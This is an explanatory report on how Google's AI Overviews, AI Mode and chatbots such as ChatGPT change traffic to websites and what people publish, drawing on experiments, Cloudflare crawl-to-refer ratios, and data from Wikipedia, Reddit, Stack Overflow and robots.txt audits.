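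Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, had put the share at 15% a year earlier. At that rate, the calculation above gives about 35 lost clicks per 1,000 searches. So the loss could have nearly tripled within a year even if overviews got no better at answering questions.

It may not keep growing in step, though. Google has been adding overviews to searches for company names. Search Engine Journal reports that a marketer who checked 100 large brands at the end of September 2026 found an overview for 93 of them. People who search for a company's name often want its website and may click through despite the overview. If more of the new overviews appear on searches like these, the average loss per overview should fall below 40%.

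### Wikipedia lost less, and Reddit may have gained

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect using Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of how many readers reach each article from search engines and has many articles in several languages. Google made overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. English articles should therefore have lost search visits compared with their German and French versions.

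They used a difference-in-differences comparison, as Calzada and Gil had done for Google News in Spain. Their data run from December 2023 to December 2024 and cover about 500,000 articles available in English and German and about 530,000 available in English and French. In the October 2026 version of the study, search visits to English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million fewer visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but they estimate that an ad-supported site losing that many page views would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

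The study's 5% loss and the experiments' 40% loss measure different things. The experiments counted only searches where an overview appeared. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted visits from all search engines and countries, including many from readers who never saw an overview. Overviews at first appeared only on Google in the United States, which supplies only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic. About 90% of searches are on Google, so overviews could at first have affected roughly 36% of visits. If the whole 5% loss came from those visits, they fell by about 14%. If each overview cut visits by 40%, a 14% drop would require overviews on about a third of the searches that used to lead those people to Wikipedia.

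That is believable for an encyclopedia, since 53% of informational searches in the experiment triggered an overview, although the experiment took place more than a year later. The calculation is rough, because Google began showing overviews in other countries, including Britain and India, in August 2024. This would have exposed more of Wikipedia's readers and so reduced the implied loss per exposed reader. Overviews also cite Wikipedia often, and a few people presumably followed those links.

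Another reason for caution is that the Wikipedia estimate has changed. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, the figure Xu and colleagues quote. A comparison with Japanese articles gives 16.5%, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use it only to support the direction of the effect, because it covers a shorter period and a rather different readership.

The main comparison also assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving in parallel if Google had changed nothing. The researchers tested how far the trends could diverge before the result became indistinguishable from zero. The result held for divergences up to 40% as large as the biggest one before May 2024 in the comparison with German, and up to 35% with French. That margin is fairly thin, and there are only five months of data from before the change. The direction of the effect is credible mostly because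 the experiments found the same direction.

At least one large site seems to have gained. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied Reddit's discussion communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary results but keeps them out of AI overviews, so the study used them as the comparison group. After overviews spread internationally in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The study measured comments rather than visits, but people have to visit Reddit to comment. The comparison group is the weak point, because anything else that held back adult communities over the same months would look like a gain for the rest.

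It makes sense, however, that the gain in Reddit comments was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in communities about facts. An overview can tell someone the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read what people there have written. The small gardening site's explanation of leaf curl is closer to the first case, though a lively forum on the site would be closer to the second.

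Zhang and colleagues also found that the extra gain for experience-based communities shrank sharply, and disappeared for comments, after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

### What publishers say they lost

Publishers themselves often report much larger losses than any of these. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

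A click-through rate is the share of people who see a link in Google's results and click it. The 89% figure was the worst case. In the experiment, the top result lost about half its clicks when an overview appeared above it. Estimates by companies that sell search-marketing tools are a little higher. Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) covers 300,000 search terms and puts the loss for top-ranking pages at 58%. SISTRIX data that PPC Land cites show the top result in Germany falling from 27 clicks per 100 searches to 11, a 59% drop. Both estimates are observational, so changes in people's habits or in Google's results page could account for part of the drop.

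An 89% loss is therefore far from typical, but it could well be accurate for some searches. Someone who searches for an actor's age has almost no reason to click if the overview gives it. The figure is a poor guide to DMG's total visits because it doesn't account for how many of its readers arrive through searches like that.

Reported declines in total search traffic are smaller when they cover a group of publishers. Digital Content Next found declines of between 1% and 25% among members who lost Google traffic in May and June 2025. According to Xu and colleagues, the median change was a 10% fall from a year earlier, and twice as many publishers lost traffic as gained it. Overviews then appeared on about 15% to 18% of searches. A 40% loss on those searches would cut Google traffic by 6% or 7%, so overviews could explain much of the 10% fall but probably not all of it.

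Losses at some individual sites are larger but harder to interpret. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google didn't make overviews a default feature until two years into that period. A travel blog called The Planet D reported a 90% loss after overviews arrived. Changes to Google's rankings can also cause a loss that large at a single site, and sites that lose nearly all their traffic are more likely to make the news than sites that lose a little.

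The same article reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Overviews don't explain most of that. In the experiment's April draft, 60% of all searches ended without a click when Google worked as usual, compared with 50% when the extension hid the overviews, so overviews accounted for about ten percentage points.

### Google's reply

Google disputes the publishers' account. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has said that the total number of clicks to websites is "relatively stable". She has also argued that the visits lost to overviews are mostly less valuable ones, from people who would have glanced at a page and left, and that someone who wants to spend ten minutes with a long article will still click.

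In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews filter out shallow visits. If they did, hiding the overviews should have brought those visits back and made the average visit in that group look worse. Visits looked no worse in that group. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. Time spent on the site didn't differ measurably either.

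People without overviews made 0.62 clicks per search, including 0.25 that an overview would have prevented. If all of those extra visits had been quick bounces, the share of visits ending within ten seconds would have risen from 18% to about 51%, which the study would easily have detected. If only 25% of them had been bounces, the share would have risen to about 21%, which a study of this size might not detect. The result therefore rules out the strong form of Reid's claim but not a mild one.

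Google has also said that the remaining clicks come from people with more intent to buy. The experiment did not measure purchases or subscriptions, and overviews appeared on only 6% of searches by people looking to buy something. Google could settle the question with its own data, but according to Search Engine Journal, Reid has not released any to support the claim about bounces.

The claim that clicks are stable depends on people searching more. With 16% fewer clicks per search, they would need to search about 19% more to keep total clicks level. In the April draft, people who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and people who didn't made about five fewer. That difference could easily be chance, but the data are also too noisy to rule out a 20% increase. Total clicks per person are a better test because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered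 an overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks over the two weeks, and people who didn't made 7.6 more. So any extra searching that overviews encouraged did not come close to replacing the lost clicks.

A two-week experiment is too short to test Google's best argument, which is about what would have happened without AI overviews. Many people now ask chatbots their questions, and Seufert describes conversations in which Google said it had to respond to ChatGPT. If overviews kept people on Google who would have left for a chatbot, they may have saved some visits that the experiment couldn't count. Total clicks could also hold steady while moving between sites, for instance from newspapers to Reddit, so publishers can lose visits even if Google's total is "relatively stable."

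### Every search in AI Mode

The third group in the experiment, who were sent to AI Mode for every search, may be a better guide to where Google is heading. Those who kept using it made 0.36 clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people using Google as usual. This comparison covers all searches, including those for which Google would not have shown an overview.

Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people either uninstalled the extension or installed another one that forced Google to show plain web results. If the people who stayed were those happiest to take an answer from an AI, they probably clicked less than the others would have, and the true loss is smaller than a third. But the researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, even if the person asked several questions, so the figure of 0.36 for AI Mode is probably too high,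 which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction with search 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than people using Google as usual. The gap may reflect the set-up more than AI Mode itself, because few people would choose to reach their bank's login page through a conversation with an AI.

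## How many readers do chatbots send back?

Google still shows ordinary links alongside its AI answers, while a chatbot gives an answer with perhaps a few links to sources. In American browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Chatbots also replace some searches that would have sent people to websites, but the evidence on how many is weaker.

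Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) calculated both percentages in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* from desktop browsing data that the audience-measurement company Comscore collected from American households. During those ten months, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search first to subscribers, then to anyone with an account, and finally, on 5 February 2025, to everyone.

### Finding conversations in a list of addresses

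Comscore records the address of each page or file that a browser requests, but not what people type. When someone opens a ChatGPT conversation, the browser requests an address that contains the conversation's ID. Shi and colleagues counted repeated loads of one conversation as a single session unless more than an hour passed between them. If the gardener asks about curling leaves at noon, reloads the conversation five minutes later and returns to it after dinner, that counts as two sessions. The data contained 409,133 sessions, and a half-hour cut-off would have added only about 5%.

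The researchers identified visits using the referrer, a line that browsers usually send to a website to show where the user clicked the link. They counted a referral when a household opened a page on another site and the referrer was ChatGPT. They ignored login pages, advertising trackers and similar addresses. They credited each ChatGPT referral to the conversation the household had loaded most recently, and each visit from Google to the household's latest search.

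The share of ChatGPT sessions that led to a website visit rose from about 2.6% in the first month to a peak of nearly 7%, still far below Google's rate. The comparison favors ChatGPT in one respect, because a session can contain many questions and a Google search contains one. In July 2025, when the data were good enough to count individual messages, 1.3% of messages led to a visit.

The gap was about as large, at 29 percentage points, when the researchers compared the two services within the same household and adjusted for the week. It also remained when they compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing, such as shopping or looking things up. But the researchers could not see the prompts, and people ask ChatGPT for many things that no website would have supplied, such as a politer version of an email. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, ChatGPT searched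 the web for only 34.5% of queries in February 2026. The low referral rate therefore partly reflects conversations that never needed a website, which take no visits away from publishers.

Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never produced a recorded referral, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google. This sounds worse than it is. The average ChatGPT household had only about seven sessions in ten months, while the average Google household made more than 200 searches. If each session has a 5.4% chance of leading to a visit, the chance that seven sessions lead to none is

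0.946⁷ ≈ 68%

so most of these households would have had no referral even if everyone clicked at the same rate.

ChatGPT and Google produced fairly similar numbers of visits relative to their use. ChatGPT produced 168,111 visits, or 41 for every 100 sessions, and Google produced 31.5 million, or 51 for every 100 searches. But only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, about 22,000, were matched to a visit, and they would have needed more than seven visits each to account for ChatGPT's total. Some people do click many links in one conversation. Others probably used ChatGPT without an account, which left few conversation records to match their visits to, so the true share of sessions with a visit may be somewhat above 5.4%. For websites as a whole, total visits matter more, and Google sent 187 times as many as ChatGPT.

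On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began showing more prominent links to brands in its answers, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight*. Pachal (2026) reports in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* that referrals rose by 157% overnight and were still at the new level in late August. Even if the share of ChatGPT sessions that include a visit also rose by 157% from its 2025 peak, it would be about 17%, a little over half of Google's rate. Many of the extra clicks went to companies' home pages, which does little for newspapers.

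### Who gets the clicks

Shi and colleagues sorted the sites that received referrals by content and by how they make money, then compared each type's share of ChatGPT's referrals with its share of Google's.

| Type of site | Share of ChatGPT's referrals minus share of Google's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reference and how-to | +13.1 |
| Online tools and software | +8.8 |
| Academic research | +5.4 |
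| Developer and technical | +4.7 |
| Social media, including video | −15.7 |
| Sites that live on advertising | −27.5 |

The last row overlaps with the others because it sorts sites by income. The small gardening site belongs in both the reference and advertising rows, so how it would fare is hard to predict.

A language model, GPT-4o, labeled the sites, and one of the researchers labeled 100 of them without seeing its answers. The two agreed on how 87 of the sites make money and on the type of content for 79. Of the eleven sites that the model had labeled as reference, the researcher gave only about six the same label. The loss for advertising sites is therefore better established than the gain for reference sites.

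Smaller sites do relatively well from ChatGPT, which spreads its referrals over more sites than Google does. Google sends a larger share of its visits to giants such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok. But ChatGPT sends few visits in total, so a site can get a larger share of them and still lose readers overall if its visitors from Google stop searching.

### Searches that move to the chatbot

Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that began to use ChatGPT regularly, meaning in at least three consecutive weeks. They compared each one with households that had not yet started but later would. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about nine a week during the first month, then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks after starting, households made 13.8 fewer searches a week than expected from the comparison, a drop equal to 39% of the 35 a week they had made before.

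The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is consistent with a fall of anywhere from 13% to 65%, and it is based only on households that started before February 2025. The timing matches earlier work by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues on people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Those people's searches fell by 21.7%, also from about week 20, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They kept typing the names of websites into Google but asked it far fewer questions. Traffic to the 500 biggest sites held up, while traffic to the millions of small sites that make up the bottom quarter of the web fell by 41.8%.

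If ChatGPT caused the whole 39% fall, its links could not make up for it. At Google's usual rate, 13.8 searches a week would have led to a website about four times. At ChatGPT's rate of 5.4% per session, a household would need about 80 sessions a week to match that. This estimate overstates the loss if the searches people moved to ChatGPT were mostly ones that seldom led to a click.

But households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who has just lost a job may take up ChatGPT and search heavily in the same month, then search less once the job hunt ends. The rise in searches at the start fits this explanation well, and some of the later fall could be a return to normal.

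The researchers therefore also studied a change whose timing households didn't choose. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to everyone in February 2025, people who had been using ChatGPT without an account began getting answers from the live web. Shi and colleagues compared 945 such households with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, the first group's ordinary searches didn't change detectably relative to the second group's. The margin of error was nearly four searches a week either way, and half of the households that gained access had been making fewer than about 19 searches a week.

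These households increased their ChatGPT use by only 0.117 sessions a week, or about one extra session every two months. That is too small an increase to have changed total searches much, whatever people did in those sessions. Searches fell by about 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched less to begin with. This amounts to 34 fewer searches for every extra ChatGPT session, far too many for the extra sessions alone to explain. Live web answers may have made people's existing ChatGPT conversations better substitutes for Google, or Comscore may have missed much of their ChatGPT use. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how many searches a conversation replaces.

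The two designs measure different changes, so a large fall in one is compatible with no change in the other. The first compares a household's browsing before and after it starts using a chatbot, which also captures the effect of whatever prompted it to start. The second isolates the effect of adding web search for people who already had the chatbot, and most of their switching may have happened earlier. Both leave out phones, and neither shows how many visits any particular website lost.

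### Pages fetched for each visitor

Publishers more often quote a different number, the crawl-to-refer ratio. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, can see both the bots that arrive at those sites and the people. It introduced the ratio in July 2025, and Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, describe the calculation:

crawl-to-refer ratio = pages fetched by all of a company's bots ÷ page visits whose referrer names the company's service

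Suppose that in one month a company's training crawler fetches 3,000 pages from the gardening site, its search crawler fetches 800 and its user-triggered fetcher fetches 200. Ten readers click through from the company's chatbot, five in a browser and five in a phone app that sends no referrer. Cloudflare would divide the 4,000 fetches by the 5 visits that have a referrer and get a ratio of 800 to 1.

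Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) gives monthly ratios for the first half of 2025. SEOmator, a company that sells search-marketing tools, collects Cloudflare's figures for 2026 in its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026).

| Company | January 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 55 | 111 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 47,778 | 484 |
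| Google | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Cloudflare counted no visits at all from the French company Mistral from August to October 2026, so Mistral has no finite ratio.

Swings this large make the ratio a poor description of how a company treats websites. Anthropic's ratio fell partly because its chatbot, Claude, gained web search with clickable sources, while Perplexity's rose mainly because its crawler fetched many more pages. Search Engine Journal found seven figures for Anthropic, ranging from 70,900 down to 2,237, all credited to Cloudflare and published within about 13 months. Most were probably right for the days they covered, but people repeated them without the dates.

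### What goes into the ratio, and what stays out

Training accounts for a good part of the imbalance. In October 2026, 43.8% of AI bots' requests on Cloudflare's network were for training, 11.6% were for search, and 3.9% were to answer a user's request. Training crawlers can't send readers back to a site. Without training crawls, the gardening site's ratio would fall from 800 to 200. Publishers may reasonably object to training on their work without payment, but they can't tell from the combined ratio whether a company's answer engine sends readers. The combined ratio also makes Google hard to compare with the others, because Googlebot serves both ordinary search and AI answers.

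The count of visits, by contrast, leaves out some people who clicked. Belson and Rhea say that Claude's app sends no referrer and that other companies' apps probably don't either, so the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. If Cloudflare could see all ten of the gardening site's readers, the ratio would be 400 instead of 800.

Missing tracking data can greatly reduce the number of visits credited to a chatbot. In October 2026 several analytics services recorded a steep drop in visits from ChatGPT. Analysts traced it to links that opened without tracking tags, which are labels in a link's address that identify the source even when the referrer is missing, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*. OpenAI confirmed a bug and began to fix it on 15 October, according to Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4* (2026).

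On SEOmator's own site, about half of the visits tagged as coming from ChatGPT in mid-September also carried a referrer. In the week of 18 October, only three of 601 did. Over roughly the same weeks, Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995, although ChatGPT was sending more people to SEOmator's site than before. OpenAI's October ratio of 782 is therefore mostly measurement error, though the imbalance is real. The September ratio of 340 is a better guide. Even if Cloudflare missed half the visits that month too, the ratio would be 170, about 46 times Google's.

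A more basic weakness is that the ratio counts fetches, while publishers lose readers to answers. An AI company that fetches the gardener's page once and uses the copy in a thousand answers does more harm than a company that fetches the page every day and never uses it, yet the first company has the better ratio. Cloudflare has argued that more than half of crawling by bots it considers legitimate refetches pages that have not changed, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*. Visits per answer would be a much more useful number, but only the AI companies can calculate it.

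Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in this subject. The post that introduced the ratio promoted its tools for blocking AI crawlers, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners ways to see bots, admit them and charge them. Chowdhury's *terms.txt* (2026) lists this interest among the ratio's caveats and notes that Cloudflare has begun to shift its pay-per-crawl scheme towards payment for use in answers. The interest doesn't make the numbers false. Cloudflare published the formula and the formula's main weakness when it introduced the ratio, and any site owner with server logs can repeat the calculation.

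Site owners should measure chatbot referrals for themselves, because the average can be badly wrong for a single site. In October 2026, Cloudflare credited Claude with more than twice as many referrals as ChatGPT across its network. SEOmator, which also counts tagged links, found that ChatGPT sent its own site 87 times as many visits as Claude.

### What one site's logs recorded

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, made a narrower comparison using the website of Glasp, which they founded. The site has pages for a large number of YouTube videos, many with an article based on the video's transcript. Over four weeks from 27 October 2026, they counted the pages ChatGPT fetched in response to users' requests and the visits that came from ChatGPT. There were 0.81 visits for every fetch.

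This ratio is hundreds of times better than OpenAI's crawl-to-refer ratio, mainly because it leaves out the training and search crawlers. It also counts visits from tagged links, so missing referrers distorted it less. But it doesn't mean that a fetch has an 81% chance of bringing a reader. About two-thirds of all visits from AI assistants went to pages that ChatGPT had not fetched during those weeks, presumably because it can also link to a page from an index. If visits from ChatGPT were split the same way, the pages it fetched got roughly one visit for every four fetches.

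Even that figure is uncertain. The authors counted only visitors who passed Glasp's bot check, so the true number of clicks was higher. The recorded rate was 0.31 during the first three days and 0.88 afterwards, but the authors collected the data for those three days late and couldn't rule out that some of it was lost. They also withheld the raw logs, and their company benefits from traffic to these pages.

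Pages with an article received between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many visits from AI assistants as pages without one, depending on the method. But Glasp had mostly written articles for pages that were already in demand, so the articles may not have caused the difference. To find out whether they did, Glasp would have to choose at random which pages get an article.

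## Do lost visits reduce what people publish?

Lost visits matter beyond the sites that lose them, because the exchange of content for visits paid for many of the pages that answer engines use. If fewer visits lead to fewer new pages, answer engines will eventually have less material to use. The evidence that people publish less is very strong for Stack Overflow and much weaker elsewhere. Even on Stack Overflow, people seem to have stopped posting mainly because they could ask a chatbot instead, which is a different problem from the loss of income that publishers warn about.

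### Who pays for the next page?

Someone who publishes for money will write a page if it is likely to earn more than it costs:

profit = visits × income per visit + other income − cost

Suppose the owner of the small gardening site is thinking about a long article on leaf curl. All the numbers here are illustrative, but two cents per visit is within the range that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used for sites that live on advertising. The article would cost $400 in time and photographs, attract 18,000 visits over its life and earn $60 in commission from a seed company:

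18,000 × $0.02 + $60 − $400 = $20

If a third of the article's visits come from Google, AI Overviews remove about 5% of the total and the profit falls to $2. If every visit comes from Google, they remove about 16%, and the owner loses $38 by writing the article. An article that would have made $200 still gets written, so the effect on publishing depends on how many pages were barely worth writing, and nobody outside the publishers knows that number. The effect would also take time to appear, because the owner has already paid for the old pages and can leave them online for almost nothing.

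One of the AI companies could pay the missing $38, but its competitors could then read the article without paying. Each company would like the article to exist but would prefer that someone else paid for it, a problem economists call free riding. Google has more reason than the others to care, since it answers most of the world's searches and would suffer much of the damage if good pages disappeared. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of a "negative feedback loop", in which answers take away visits, publishers earn less and write less, and the answers have poorer sources as a result.

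Volunteers don't fit the formula well, because they earn nothing per visit. They write to help people or to build a reputation, but they still need visitors to post questions for them to answer.

### Stack Overflow's questions

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow. Anyone can read the posts, and AI companies have trained models on them. Two early studies measured what happened there in the months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

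*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from Stack Overflow's longer decline. Two of the sites served Russian and Chinese programmers, who could not officially use ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

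Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic. They found newer users were the most likely to stop asking questions.

Both studies ended in the first half of 2023, and the decline since then has been far larger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database, which leaves out deleted questions:

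| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT launched | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had already nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers blame that decline on a culture of closing questions quickly and being harsh to beginners. But if the number had kept falling at the same pace, the site would still have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026.

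Basic programming questions have declined more than advanced ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that by November 2025 the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. Among Python questions, the share of basic ones fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If the total number of Python questions also fell by 80%, then for every 100 asked before, the number of basic questions fell from 33 to about 1, and the number of advanced questions fell from 15 to about 11.

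These numbers are rough. Han and colleagues had a language model grade the difficulty of the questions and checked it against questions that four people had all graded the same way. The four agreed on 124 of 324 questions, so people often disagree about what counts as difficult. A separate measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, also rose.

Losing the basic questions probably does little harm, because earlier answers cover most of them. The archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, which also notes that the number of new questions does not measure how many people read the old ones.

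The loss is more serious for new software, which the archive doesn't cover. A programmer who solves an unusual problem with a chatbot leaves the solution in a private conversation, where the next person with that problem can't find it. The chatbot's owner may learn from the conversation, but its competitors can't, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider a threat to competition. They also doubt that AI-written text can replace the missing human text as training data. So far, though, AI has become much better at programming even as posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply.

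The people who wrote the answers may be leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were disproportionately likely to withdraw, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). This is compatible with what Burtch and colleagues found about newer users, because if beginners ask most of the questions that experts answer, experts have fewer to answer once the beginners leave.

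Stack Overflow's managers deny that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says its public site is only one part of its business, it sells knowledge tools to other companies, and its content helps train AI models. In terms of the formula, it has found other income, but that income goes to the company, and the volunteers still have few new questions to answer.

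### Wikipedia's editors and Unsplash's photographers

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost editors is thin. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write articles with the same titles as 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. They compared the articles the model could imitate well with those it could not. After ChatGPT's launch, the first group lost views relative to the second. It also lost edits relative to the second, but that difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

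However, activity on the articles that ChatGPT could imitate barely changed. The gap opened mostly because activity on the other articles rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the other articles probably included many about recent events, which attract readers and editors for reasons unrelated to AI.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) studied twelve language editions of Wikipedia in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, six of them in languages spoken mostly where ChatGPT was available. They found no significant drop in reading or editing, though growth may have been slower in those six. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Wikipedia's human page views were about 8% lower by 2025 than a year earlier, and the Wikimedia Foundation blamed generative AI and social media. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer new editors, but Lyu and colleagues caution that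 editors may react more slowly than readers.

Photographers reacted faster, though to the release of their work for AI research rather than to lost visits. In the summer of 2020 the stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images for AI research and allowed commercial use. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers whose work was included with those whose work was not. The photographers whose work was included left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly, so the site lost some of its best contributors.

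This happened about two years before AI image generators reached the public, so the photographers had not yet lost customers to them. They may have objected to the use itself or expected the competition that came later. Goldberg and Lam (2026), cited by Liu, found that when one stock image marketplace began accepting AI-generated images, sales of its other images fell by 28%. Whichever reason the photographers had, sending them more visitors might not have brought them back.

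### Why Reddit did better

AI Overviews seem to have raised the number of comments on Reddit by 12%. Almost all of the increase came from new participants, since Zhang and colleagues found that the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The number of new posts did not change detectably, so the overviews seem to have brought people into existing discussions. That counts as more publishing on a site where replies are much of the content. Smaller communities gained most in proportion, with comments rising by 56% in the second-smallest quarter by number of subscribers and by 10% in the largest.

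ChatGPT doesn't seem to have reduced requests for help on Reddit, at least at first. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, money and computers, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The share of AI-written posts rose two or three percentage points more in the advice communities, too little to hide a fall of the size that earlier researchers had reported.

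Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. The comparison often showed apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust small estimates from before-and-after comparisons, perhaps including the 25% for Stack Overflow. But those different rates can't plausibly explain a fall from 109,120 questions a month to 969.

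Reddit has two advantages over most websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that it seldom ranks among the top ordinary results, yet it is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most. An overview can therefore make Reddit more visible, whereas Wikipedia was already near the top of the page. Reddit also gets income that the gardening site can't, from a licensing deal it signed with Google in February 2024. Zhang and colleagues found no jump in comments in the month after the deal, so the deal alone probably doesn't explain the later rise.

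Reddit also lets people socialize. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in its communities for software developers, even though these covered the same topics as Stack Overflow, and they credit the stronger social ties there. A chatbot can explain an error message, but someone who also wants to complain about it to other programmers still has a reason to visit Reddit.

### Newsroom cuts

The formula best describes commercial publishers, but the evidence about them comes mostly from their owners' statements. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55%, and that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of a "decimation of search traffic". At least three of the businesses Google invited to an October 2024 summit for website creators have since closed.

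Owners who cut jobs have a reason to blame something outside their control, and the timing doesn't fit AI Overviews well. When Business Insider's 55% fall was measured in the spring of 2025, overviews were probably reducing the average site's clicks from Google by only about 7%. Something else, such as a shift to chatbots, probably caused most of the fall. The research firm Seer Interactive found that clicks on unpaid results fell by 41% in a year even on searches without an overview, and the cause is unclear.

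The visits that publishers lose may also be worth more than average. Padilla and colleagues found that people who started using chatbots saw fewer display advertisements on websites, and that the drop was concentrated among those who shop online most. Advertisers pay more to reach these people, so publishers' income could fall faster than their visits.

Even if we knew how much income a publisher had lost, we would not know which articles it would stop publishing. A publisher losing income has most reason to drop expensive work that earns little, such as months of reporting on a small town's water supply, unless subscribers or donors pay for it. It could cut that reporting and still publish as many articles as before by rewriting press releases, which costs almost nothing.

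### What users get in return

People use AI answers because they save time. Cornelißen points out that a programmer with an error message now gets an answer in seconds, without the risk of having the question closed as a duplicate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite randomized trials in which language models made people faster or better at programming, professional writing and customer support.

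For search, by a rough calculation, users probably gain more than sites lose. If users' time is worth $10 an hour and a visit is worth two cents to the gardening site, an AI Overview only has to save the user about seven seconds for each visit it prevents to be worth more than the visit. Most overviews probably do, provided the answer is right, since opening a page and finding the relevant paragraph usually takes longer.

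That calculation assumes the article exists. If the owner never writes the leaf curl article because it would lose $38, the roughly 15,000 visits it would still have received don't happen. If each visit was worth ten cents to the reader, readers lose $1,500 in total.

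## How many sites refuse AI crawlers, and what does refusing cost?

A publisher that loses readers to AI answers can use its robots.txt file to ask AI companies to stop taking its pages. Roughly one in ten popular websites now refuses some AI crawlers this way, and about half of reputable news sites do. Sites refuse training crawlers more often than the search crawlers that supply AI answers. Refusing training crawlers probably does a site almost no harm. Refusing search crawlers may lose it some readers, though the evidence for that is thin.

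### From GPTBot to one site in ten

Few website owners named AI crawlers in robots.txt before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawlers would follow the file. In the best-known early audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked about 14,000 websites whose text had gone into common training datasets and found that restrictions were rising quickly. Robots.txt files closed only 5% of one dataset, C4, to crawlers, but websites' terms of service, which crawlers don't normally read, restricted 45% of it, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*.

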